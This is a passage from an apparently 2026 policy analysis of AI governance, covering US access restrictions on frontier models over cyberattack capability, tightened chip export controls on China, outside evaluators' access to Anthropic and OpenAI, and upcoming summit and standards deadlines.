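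Binding restrictions did appear, mostly in response to a specific and visible threat. The US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring because of its skill at cyberattacks, then controlled access to other leading models. By Nolan's account, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into tiers, because officials thought its abilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Officials acted on what the models could do, so the evidence that the threat caused the restrictions does not rest on timing alone.

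These restrictions limited who could use a finished model but did not prevent a laboratory from developing a stronger one. They came with few published rules and lasted weeks. They show that the American government can hold back a release when it believes the danger is immediate, even during a race with China. Fear of cyberattacks on banks was enough to prompt them, but fear that some future AI might escape human control had not led to any comparable order by December.

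The autumn's other binding measure targeted China. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. When Bessent announced the understanding on military AI, he also told his interviewer that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who reasons this way will want to go faster as he becomes more afraid.

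Laboratories have become somewhat more open to outsiders. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI made a similar arrangement with four outside organisations in November, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), though it can ask them to delay publication. Fudenberg and Koh recommended this kind of openness to make pacing more stable. But the evaluators cannot order a laboratory to stop, and there is not yet a pacing agreement for them to check.

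The next few weeks will test some of these promises. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could define which incidents their channel covers. The companies in the Accord have until the end of the month to appoint their auditors. The standards due in January will show whether the administration intends to set any limits strict enough to affect companies.
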